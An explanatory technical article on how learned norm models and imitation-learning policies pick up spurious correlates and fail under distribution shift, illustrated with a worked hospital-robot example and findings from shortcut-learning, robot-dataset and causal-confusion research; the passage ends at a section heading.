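# Spurious correlates in learned norm models and their failure under distribution shift

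## What a norm model learns and what can go wrong

A norm model is a learned function that scores how likely a situation or an action is to violate a norm. Engineers use one when a robot or a software agent has to follow rules that nobody has written down in full, as is the case with most rules people live by. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) points out that even a numerical speed limit is open to interpretation, since poor visibility or children nearby can change which speeds are acceptable. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care home where a newcomer, human or robot, has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when the television channel may be changed and how people line up for snacks. The newcomer has to learn this almost entirely from how the others behave and react.

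Examples of good and bad conduct always include details that are irrelevant to the rule. If every forbidden act in the training data involved a red object and no permitted act did, redness would predict violations as well as the real reason does, and a model could not learn from those data which one matters. Redness would then be a spurious correlate. A model that relies on it will score well as long as the colour and the real reason occur together, but when they no longer do, it will flag harmless acts that involve red objects and pass forbidden acts that don't.

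### How an agent uses the model

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The simplest way to make it respect a norm is to subtract a penalty from that reward:

R(s, a) = R_task(s, a) − λ · v(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, R_task is the reward for completing the task, and v is the norm model's predicted violation score, from 0 to 1. The norm weight λ sets how many points of task reward a predicted violation of 1 cancels out. If an action earns 10 points of task reward and λ is 20, the agent gains from the action when v is below 0.5 and loses when it is above.

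Li and colleagues use the same formula in their benchmark, a grid world with a hidden rule, except that the penalty follows an actual sanction from the community. A deployed agent usually has to act before anybody objects, so a prediction replaces the sanction. This substitution causes the problem, because the agent maximises a quantity that contains v even when v is wrong.

Designers need not guess the weight λ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from an agent that must keep its expected cost under a fixed bound. The standard dual form of that problem is again reward minus λ times cost, with λ determined by the bound. Setting the weight by hand can be difficult. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, noted that an agent trained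 on a plain sum may pursue one term and ignore the other, or settle on a compromise that neither finishes the task nor respects the norm. They had more success using the norm signal to re-rank the agent's options at each step.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, also applied the penalty when the agent chose an action. Their agents played 25 text adventure games and estimated the future reward, Q, of each action. The researchers subtracted 10 from Q whenever a classifier's immorality score passed a threshold, which in effect banned the action. Harm to others, weighted by severity, fell from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode, and progress through the games barely changed. With the true labels in place of the classifier, harm fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining harm came from the norm model's mistakes. A version that subtracted 10 times the raw score did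 worse than the thresholded one on both harm and progress, because noise in the score directly affected the agent's choices.

More recent work applies the same idea without retraining the agent. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) blended the action probabilities of trained agents with those of a violation classifier. With the two weighted equally, violations dropped from 162 to about 100, where 100 is the score of an agent acting at random, and game points dropped from 29.7 to 15.6. The designer chooses how much task reward to give up, but in all of these designs the agent acts on the model's score.

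### Where norm models come from

Norm models are usually learned in one of four ways. In imitation, a learner copies what people did in each situation, and the norm stays implicit in the copied behaviour. In constraint inference, the learner knows the reward and watches demonstrations by agents that obey the rule. It looks for moves that would have increased the reward but that the demonstrators avoided, and infers that those moves are forbidden. A violation classifier learns from conduct that people have labelled or sanctioned. Al Nahian and colleagues took their classifier from earlier work on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. Preference learning asks people which of two behaviours they prefer and fits a score to the answers. In the standard model, set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun,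 2026), the probability that a person prefers one behaviour depends only on the difference between the two scores.

All four kinds of data record how a norm affected people's behaviour or judgement, but seldom why. The learner has to infer the reason, and may instead learn any feature that accompanied it in the data.

### Causes, correlates and two kinds of error

The cause of a violation is the feature that makes the behaviour a violation, whatever else is present. A spurious correlate coincides with violations in the training data but does not make behaviour a violation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) defines spurious features for learned rewards in nearly the same way, as features that earned reward in the preference data but are "not intrinsically tied to acceptability in deployment."

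A correlate is spurious if it does not contribute to the wrongness of an act, even if it predicts wrongness very well. It can predict better than any available measurement of the cause, and a learner will pick it up when it does.

A norm model can raise a false alarm by flagging permitted behaviour, or miss a violation by passing forbidden behaviour. These errors are rarely equally serious. A false alarm usually leaves a job undone, whereas a missed violation allows the harm that the norm was meant to prevent. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore judged their classifiers mainly by recall, the share of real violations that a classifier catches, and reached a respectable average of 89.6%. However, this average cannot be used to tell which features the classifiers relied on, or how recall would change if those features stopped tracking violations.

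### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies between rooms and must not enter a room during an examination. At each doorway, its norm model receives two inputs: whether a door sign is up, and a sensor reading that indicates whether an examination is under way.

Half of the doorways in the training data have an examination under way. Staff put the sign up for 95% of examinations, and it is also up at 5% of the other doorways, perhaps because somebody forgot to take it down. The sensor is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the sign. The hospital then opens a new wing where the signs go up at random. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 doorways from the training data and 1,000 in the new wing, assuming that examinations are equally common in both and that half of the signs in the new wing are up.

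| Per 1,000 doorways | Training wards | New wing |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, sign up | 475 | 250 |
| Examination, sign down | 25 | 250 |
| No examination, sign up | 25 | 250 |
| No examination, sign down | 475 | 250 |
| Correct verdicts from the sign alone | 950 | 500 |
| Correct verdicts from the sensor alone | 800 | 800 |

The examination is the cause, because it makes entry wrong with or without a sign. The sign is a spurious correlate, and the sensor reading is an imperfect measurement of the cause.

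Per 1,000 doorways in the training wards, a model that uses only the sign makes 25 false alarms and misses 25 violations, while a model that uses only the sensor makes 100 errors of each kind. Training for accuracy therefore favours the sign. Tests on new doorways from the same wards would only confirm this choice, since the sign would again be right about 95% of the time.

In the new wing, the sensor works as well as before, but the sign-based model makes 250 false alarms and misses 250 violations. This is no better than a coin toss. As long as half the doorways have an examination and the signs carry no information, the model is right half the time, however many signs are up.

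### Two ways for the situation to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) treats shifts like the one in the new wing, where the world itself changed, as interventions on the causal process that generates the data. In the training wards, an examination led somebody to put up the sign. In the new wing, something else determines whether the sign is up, so that link is gone, but an examination still makes entry wrong and still triggers the sensor. The paper lists selection bias, where the data come from an unrepresentative part of the world, among the shifts that interventions describe poorly.

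A shift can also come from the agent. Even if nothing in the old wards changes, the robot might start using connecting doors between treatment rooms to make faster deliveries. These doors have no signs, and the porters whose rounds supplied the training data never used them. The norm model then has to judge doorways unlike any in its data because the robot got better at its task.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this process in language models. A reward model learns from human comparisons of answers that an initial model produced. Further training then changes the answers until they no longer resemble the ones people compared. The reward model's score keeps rising while their quality, as judged by people, stalls or falls. Even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not solve this,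 because the reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit to the old answers will usually differ from the best fit to the new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a distribution shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which some mechanism of the interaction has changed: the starting states, the observations, the way chosen actions take effect, the transitions between states, or the rewards. If an agent reaches poorly covered states while all of these stay fixed, the paper classes the problem as one of data coverage. The broader definition includes both cases and suits norm models better, since the model's errors do the same harm whatever caused them. The distinction still matters in practice. A hospital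 needs to collect data in its new wing only once, unless the signs change again. When the agent's own optimisation causes the shift, fresh data help only until the agent moves on to other states, and the penalty may itself steer it towards states where the predicted violation is wrongly low.

### Arbitrary rules that a community does enforce

A norm model that gives weight to an odd, seemingly useless feature may be right to do so, because human groups enforce many rules with no evident purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these "silly rules". Following a silly rule, such as a dress code, brings nobody a direct material benefit, whereas following what they call an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits someone else.

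The main example comes from ethnographers' work among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine. A machine learning to make arrows might well dismiss the smoked feathers as a coincidence and break a rule by leaving them out. One man in the village, who made very long arrows with brightly coloured feathers, was mocked for it by the others and did not socialise with them. The uselessness of a practice is therefore weak evidence about whether it is a norm, and the community's response to someone who departs from it is much better evidence.

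*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses "spurious" differently, for silly rules that have no material point but that a community does enforce. A spurious correlate differs in that nobody enforces it. If nurses reprimanded anyone who walked past a raised hospital sign, even into an empty room, the raised sign would itself make walking past a violation of a real, if fussy, rule. In the example they object only to interrupted examinations, so the sign is a spurious correlate.

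Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can tell enforced rules from habits. A newcomer joined a group of AI agents who shared their reasoning about exam questions only with those who followed a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Anyone else got the reply "No response." The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied both the norm and the habits, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the newcomer wrote that it also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Newcomers designed to attend to sanctions copied less but did not stop. Making the habits harmful to copy did not help either. When answers had a limit of 200 words and the habits included opening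 with a sonnet, the strongest model tested lost more than half of both its accuracy and its norm-following. Young children in comparable experiments cut back on pointless imitation once it had a downside.

Li and colleagues got a milder result. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on eight norms it had already mastered, but gave every other agent an unrelated behaviour that carried no sanction. The model kept a perfect record on six of the eight and never named the extra behaviour as the norm. However, the test was easier because every sanction in that benchmark was public and immediate, with a red cross on the offender, and because it covered only norms the model had learned without the distraction. In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer that broke the norm received a refusal with no hint of what it had done wrong, which is closer to how people usually show disapproval.

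## Why training prefers the coincidence to the cause

The hospital robot's norm model receives both the door sign and the sensor reading at each doorway, and could use each to correct errors in the other. In the training wards, however, even the best possible combination of the two gives the same verdict as the sign alone.

### Weighing the sign against the sensor

Half of the doorways in the training wards have an examination under way, so the odds of an examination start at 1 to 1. Each input then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: the probability of that input during an examination, divided by its probability at other times. A raised sign multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a positive sensor reading multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A lowered sign or a negative reading divides them by the same numbers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each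 input a weight in log-odds:

- sign: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- sensor: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

Because the sensor's errors are independent of the sign, the best possible predictor adds the two inputs' weights, counting each as positive if its input indicates an examination and negative if it indicates none. It predicts an examination when the total is above zero.

| Sign | Sensor | Total log-odds | Predicted probability of an examination | Actual frequency in the new wing |
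|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Positive | +4.33 | 99% | 80% |
| Up | Negative | +1.56 | 83% | 20% |
| Down | Positive | −1.56 | 17% | 80% |
| Down | Negative | −4.33 | 1% | 20% |

The sensor changes the model's confidence but never its decision, because 1.39 is less than 2.94. This works well in the training wards, where the two inputs disagree at 230 of every 1,000 doorways and the sign is right at 190 of those. In the new wing they disagree at 500 of every 1,000, and the sensor is right at 400 of those, but the model still follows the sign. Its accuracy therefore falls from 95% to 50%, the same as it would be without the sensor.

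The model has learned the correct probabilities for its training data, so a larger sample from the same wards would only make its estimates of 2.94 and 1.39 more precise. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from human demonstrations, makes the same point about camera images. If the images contain misleading correlations, the features a robot learns from them will fail to explain the person's actions, however many demonstrations the person gives.

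### Three conditions, and what an ideal learner would do

The example combines three conditions: the cause and the correlate are statistically dependent in the training data, the cause is noisy or hard to read, and the correlate is easy to learn.

The model uses the signs because of the dependence in the training wards. If the signs had gone up at random there too, their log-odds would have been ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the model would have ignored them. Noise in the measurement of the cause also matters, because it lets the correlate improve the prediction. A sensor that was right 99% of the time would have a weight of 4.60, enough to outweigh the sign, and the best predictor would then score 99% in both places.

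A better sensor could solve the hospital's problem if the learner were ideal, but what a neural network learns also depends on how easily it can extract a feature from its input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They accept that some reliance on a correlate is optimal, as it is for the robot, and measure only the reliance beyond what a statistically optimal classifier would show. In their synthetic data this excess was often large, and networks preferred the less reliable feature once it was easy enough to extract.

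A feature's availability can depend on something as simple as its size. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the colour of the larger shape even when it was the less reliable guide. Similarly, agents trained in mazes may go by an object's colour rather than its shape. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to classify birds photographed against land or water. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks more accurate on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds. A robot that inspected doorways through a camera would probably have the same difficulty, since a large, bright sign fills more of the image than a glimpse of a patient behind a curtain.

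### Simplicity bias

Simple features are especially available. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple models, and researchers have often welcomed it as an explanation of why large networks generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. Their example is a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. A very simple rule based on colour fails on polar bears, while a complicated rule based on shape is almost always right.

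One of their experiments closely resembles the hospital example. The data contained one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, but scrambling all the complex features made no difference. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent from the training data, so they could learn the better features. In the same way, a network could learn to rely on the door sign instead of an error-free sensor with a complicated signal.

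The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. Combining several independently trained networks did not remove the bias, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. All of these datasets are artificial. In the experiment with the 95% feature, the complex features were made of alternating bands, which few real causes resemble, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to other data.

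### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one mechanism that can produce such a bias. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, an example's influence on the adjustment is one minus the probability the model already assigns to the right answer. Examples the model handles well therefore have little further effect.

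In the hospital, an untrained model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so each doorway starts with an influence of 0.5. Correct sensor readings push the sensor's weight up and incorrect ones push it down, which leaves a net push of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30 per doorway. If the model learns the sign first, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 at 95% of doorways, and the influence of those doorways drops to 0.05. The other 5% have an influence of 0.95, but they are so few that the average influence is only 0.095. The net push towards the sensor falls to 0.095 × 0.6 = 0.057, less than a fifth of what it was.

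In a model with just two inputs, this only causes a delay, and the sensor eventually reaches its proper weight of 1.39. But if the sign had never been wrong in training, the model could have kept increasing the sign's weight, and the push to increase the sensor's weight would have shrunk towards zero. A large network may reach a similar state by memorising the exceptions. That could explain why the networks in the experiment with the 95% feature fitted at least 98% of their training examples but scored only about 95% on new ones.

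*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength. It also demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line just sufficient, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual regularisation methods did not restore the curve. Starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant feature is the right one, ignoring weak features makes the network less likely to overfit.

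Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the slower feature often doesn't catch up, even when training runs for a long time. In their analysis, the remaining error for each feature shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the training step size, t is time and κ measures how strongly the network and the data together favour that feature. If κ were five times as large for the sign as for the sensor, 55% of the sensor's error would remain when the sign's had fallen to 5%. Features shared by the majority of examples have a larger κ. They also keep more influence after training ends, because the examples within each group vary.

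Lim and colleagues prove this for linear networks, which Hermann and colleagues had found largely free of availability bias. The earlier proof assumes that variation within each class is very small, and under that assumption the lasting imbalance disappears from Lim and colleagues' analysis too. Real data vary a good deal within each class, which favours the more pessimistic newer result.

Training choices can still weaken the preference. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on spurious features, across many datasets and architectures. They attribute much of the effect to examples in which the correlate points to the wrong answer. At high learning rates, the network gets these examples confidently wrong, and under cross-entropy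 loss, confident mistakes influence the next weight update most. Raising the learning rate presumably helps only if the data contains some such examples, like the 50 doorways per 1,000 where the sign is wrong.

### How coincidences get into the data

Hospital staff put up the sign because of the examination, so its correlation with the cause is not a coincidence. Many other correlates come from how people collect data. They usually record demonstrations in batches, each with one demonstrator, one location and one set of objects. Anything that stays constant within a batch can become a correlate of the behaviour recorded in it.

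In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to place a cup on the left or the right, following a written instruction. In the training demonstrations, the cup was always purple when it went left and green when it went right. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. When the researchers swapped the colours, SmolVLA, a small model, never followed the colour over the instruction, while a variant with an older vision-language component did so in 17.5% of trials. They then repeated the training with a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration, and the rates rose to 27.5% and 100% respectively. Two weak coincidences that always occur together can evidently mislead a policy much more often than one.

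The towel was also a clue to location, and locations often vary with tasks without anyone planning it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases from existing robot datasets. In one from Berkeley, people moved around behind the robot during recording, and the background happened to change when the task did. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, scenes and tasks changed together. In the third, only the lighting changed, occasionally and regardless of the task, which created no misleading link. Variation is therefore harmless if it is independent of the behaviour.

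A model can also come to rely on an object's position in a scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making test that recombines familiar positions and colours into new instructions. Policies tended to reach for the object in a salient position, such as the top one, whatever the instruction was.

Demonstrator identity is harder to isolate, because people tend to record in their own surroundings. For *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020), 32 participants each filmed their daily cooking in their own kitchen, so a person's hands and habits always appear with the same worktop and utensils. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) reports that a model trained on these videos recognised 39.9% of actions by participants it had seen in training and 25.4% by new ones. It is impossible to tell how much of this gap is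 due to the person and how much to the kitchen, because every new participant also had a new kitchen.

Personal style can be enough to identify someone. The *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022) contains recordings of people steering robots considerately through crowds. In one test, a network was trained to name the driver using 16 drives by two demonstrators along the same campus route. From ten seconds of sensor data it was right 74.48% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The sample is small, but the finding matters for norms because both drivers were behaving acceptably. If one of them had supplied most of the examples of forbidden conduct and the other most of the permitted ones, a norm model could have learned to flag the first driver's style.

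### A dataset made of separate pieces

Xing and colleagues also explain why pooling many batches does not remove these coincidences and can even create them. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations recorded independently at many sites. The 27 sub-datasets they analysed barely overlap. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Such data are used to train policies, which choose movements rather than score violations, but pooled recordings used to train a norm model would have the same structure.

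Their mathematical model has two sub-datasets of equal size. Let u be whatever determines the right action, such as the instruction, and let v be something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent, so neither sub-dataset contains a spurious correlation on its own. The two sub-datasets share no values of u or v.

Mutual information, I(u, v), measures how many bits of information about u one gains by learning v. In the pooled data it is exactly 1 bit, because the viewpoint reveals which half an example came from and nothing else. Xing and colleagues compare this with the entropies H(u) and H(v), which measure in bits how varied each factor is:

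Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

When the halves are disjoint, H(u) is the average of the entropies in the two halves plus 1 bit for which half it is, and the same goes for H(v). With C for the sum of all four entropies within the halves, the formula becomes

Ī(u, v) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each half contains a single task filmed from a single viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. If each half contains four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3.

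Despite the fall from 1 to 1/3, the mutual information remains 1 bit throughout, and the viewpoint still identifies the half with certainty. More variety within the halves gives a model more to learn besides the coincidence, but only overlap between the halves can remove the coincidence, and a few shared cases are not enough if the proportions remain lopsided. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on Ī that reaches zero when the halves share all their values, but their proof also requires the shared values to be equally common in both halves, a condition they do not state. Suppose that examinations and raised signs each occur at 95% of doorways in one ward and 5% in another, independently within each ward. Every value occurs in both wards, so the bound is zero, yet in the pooled data the sign and the examination are both present or both absent at 90.5% of doorways.

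Xing and colleagues add that availability should lead training to favour the scene over the instruction. In a linear model, the first gradient for a factor grows in proportion to the distance between its values in the two halves. Across Open X-Embodiment, scenes lie further apart than instructions, since most instructions are variations on picking up, placing, opening and closing.

The behaviour of three robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment fits this account. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task comes from one sub-dataset and the Coke task occurs only in another, so the policies had evidently learned to choose the task by something other than the instruction.

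The researchers used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, to vary one factor at a time. Each task was to move a bowl to a plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. Half of the training data paired some starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with different angles. The researchers then swapped the angles for testing. Human raters scored each attempt from 0, if the robot followed the instruction, to 1, if it clearly performed the task paired with that camera angle in training.

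Widening the range of angles within each half, or reducing the distance between the two ranges, made all three models tested rely less on the angle. The models usually stopped doing the wrong task before they could complete the right one. More starting positions helped two of the models but not the third, which received no language and so had little information about what the task was. Variety made results worse when it came with a new coincidence. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate one for each task, cut the success of the model MiniVLA on swapped cases to zero.

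On a real robot, the team fine-tuned π0, a large policy already trained on extensive robot data, to move one object filmed by a left-hand camera and another filmed by a right-hand camera. When the team swapped the cameras, the policy scored 0.6 for reliance on the viewpoint and succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, reduced the score to 0 and raised success to 75%. A less demanding alternative, generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position, gave a score of 0.15 and a success rate of 55%.

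Xing and colleagues also edited the recorded images to swap objects between scenes, a method related to repair by counterfactual pairs. Reliance on the scene fell from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation and from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. The real-robot tests had only about ten trials per condition, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but all the effects go in the predicted direction. The researchers did not establish which correlates policies pick up from the full Open X-Embodiment collection, or whether editing would work at that scale.

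Later work has reproduced the viewpoint effect. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary policy never completed the instructed task from a swapped viewpoint and scored 0.73 for reliance on the view. Gerigk and colleagues compared more models on a two-task version. With the viewpoints far apart, π0 and its successor π0.5 attempted the wrong task in 99% and 100% of swapped cases. The much smaller SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one only 10% of the time.

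All of these models were trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine how much a model relies on a coincidence. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's vision-language component with the one used in π0, the new model depended strongly on the viewpoint. In the models they examined internally, the viewpoint influenced the planned action in the early layers, and the models differed in whether later layers used the instruction to correct that influence. Neither a model's size nor its general benchmark scores predicted how much it relied on the viewpoint. If one norm model passes a test for a correlate, that is therefore weak evidence that a different architecture trained on the same recordings would also pass.

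## Causal confusion when a norm is learned by imitation

The towels, camera angles and door signs described so far were in place before the demonstrator acted, but imitation adds correlates that the demonstrator's own actions create. Each action changes what the cameras and sensors record a moment later, so the recordings contain traces of each decision as well as the reasons for it. Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on features that correlate with the demonstrator's choices instead of the features that caused them.

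The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. One network receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and because the light comes on only after braking, this network does not brake for a pedestrian in the road. The example is imaginary, but real systems can be checked for the same symptom, which is that the learner with more information performs worse.

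### How past actions confound present ones

De Haan and colleagues explain the fault with a causal graph. Let X_t be the learner's inputs at time t and A_t the expert's action. Some of the inputs cause the action and the others, the nuisance variables, do not. The previous inputs and the previous action, together called Z_t, influence all the present inputs. In the car, two chains start from the same pedestrian:

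- pedestrian at t−1 → braking at t−1 → light on at t
- pedestrian at t−1 → pedestrian at t → braking at t

The light at time t therefore predicts braking at time t but does not cause it. Z_t is a confounder, a common cause that makes its two effects correlated.

Once the network drives, its own past actions replace the expert's in the first chain, and the correlation no longer holds. A robust imitator would have to predict what the expert would do if someone set the inputs by hand, written p(A | do(X)). Switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can match the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has identified the right causes.

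Held-out error does not reveal the fault because the held-out recordings also show the expert driving. The light still comes on when the expert brakes, so a network that uses the light scores well.

Statistics on the recordings do not reliably separate causes from nuisance variables. A common test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known. In one of the simulated tasks, the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the past, all three figures fell below 0.03, and the nuisance variable's was the highest. The test failed because the previous state and action almost completely determined the present state, so even the real causes added almost no information. Such predictability is common in physical systems, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner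 has to intervene.

### More information, worse driving

The researchers looked for the symptom in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One group of networks also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra input number or as a symbol on the screen. The other group received random noise in place of the number, or the ordinary screen. Both groups had the same demonstrations and network designs.

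Networks trained with and without the previous action as an input both reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. When they controlled the task, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the networks that received the previous action predicted held-out moves better but played worse.

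These experiments included the nuisance variable on purpose. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues cite a driving study by Wang, Devin and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
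| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

History improved the predictions, but the car drove little more than half as far and collided almost twice as often. The collision counts vary widely, so the size of that increase is uncertain. Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the worse driving, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse too. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history caused the problem, though the car's past actions seem the most likely cause.

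The problem persists seven years later. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often hurts performance. Its own policy receives a few meaningful past moments instead of the full record. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They mention two well-known forms: the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that knows its speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its last action. Each has so far needed its own fix.

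Guo and colleagues studied robots that learn from corrections, which is also how people often teach norms. A human operator takes over when a large, fixed base model is about to go wrong, and a small module learns the difference between the operator's action and the base model's, which is then added to the base model's action. If the module also receives the base action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's entire behaviour from a handful of takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the base model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a module that received the base action lowered the success rate to 40%, while adding one that received only the size of the intended movement raised it to 95%. The researchers prove that the first module's task is equivalent to plain behavioural cloning, however much data it has. The damage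 seems to come mainly from learning so much from so few examples, so this is a less typical case of causal confusion than the brake light.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the hospital. A real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls had coincided with a white background. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally and made the stacked book fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. Tracing the failures to the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. A simpler method, which compared failed attempts with successful ones, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause.

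### Copying a trace of compliance

A robot that learns a norm by watching people obey it may mistake a side effect of their compliance for the reason they comply. Suppose the hospital's porters push trolleys with a lamp that lights up when the brake is on, and the robot has the same lamp. Each recording starts as a porter reaches a doorway and contains ten frames, one per second. If an examination is under way, the porter brakes and waits throughout the recording, so the lamp is dark in the first frame and lit in the other nine. If there is no examination, the porter keeps moving and the lamp stays dark.

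In 1,000 recordings, half of them with examinations, there are 5,000 frames of waiting and 5,000 of moving. The lamp agrees with the porter's action in 95% of the 10,000 frames, and the examination sensor agrees in 80%. As with the door sign, even the best single-frame predictor is no more accurate with the sensor than without it. A lit lamp always means waiting. When the lamp is dark and the sensor is positive, the odds of waiting start even, the lamp divides them by ten, and the sensor multiplies them by four. That leaves odds of 0.4 to 1, so the model still predicts that the porter will move on.

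On its first delivery, the robot reaches each doorway with its brake off and its lamp dark, so it enters every time. Per 1,000 doorways, it misses all 500 violations, twice as many as the robot that trusted the signs missed in the new wing, even though it is working in the same wards where the porters made the recordings. If it stopped for some other reason, the lit lamp would keep it stopped, which is the inertia problem again.

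A lamp that a colleague lit outside a door would be useful evidence, because the colleague may have noticed an examination, but a lamp the robot lit itself only shows what the robot has just done. The same confusion can occur in learned rewards, but it is easiest to see in imitation, where the same person produces both the copied action and the trace it leaves.

### Searching for the right inputs

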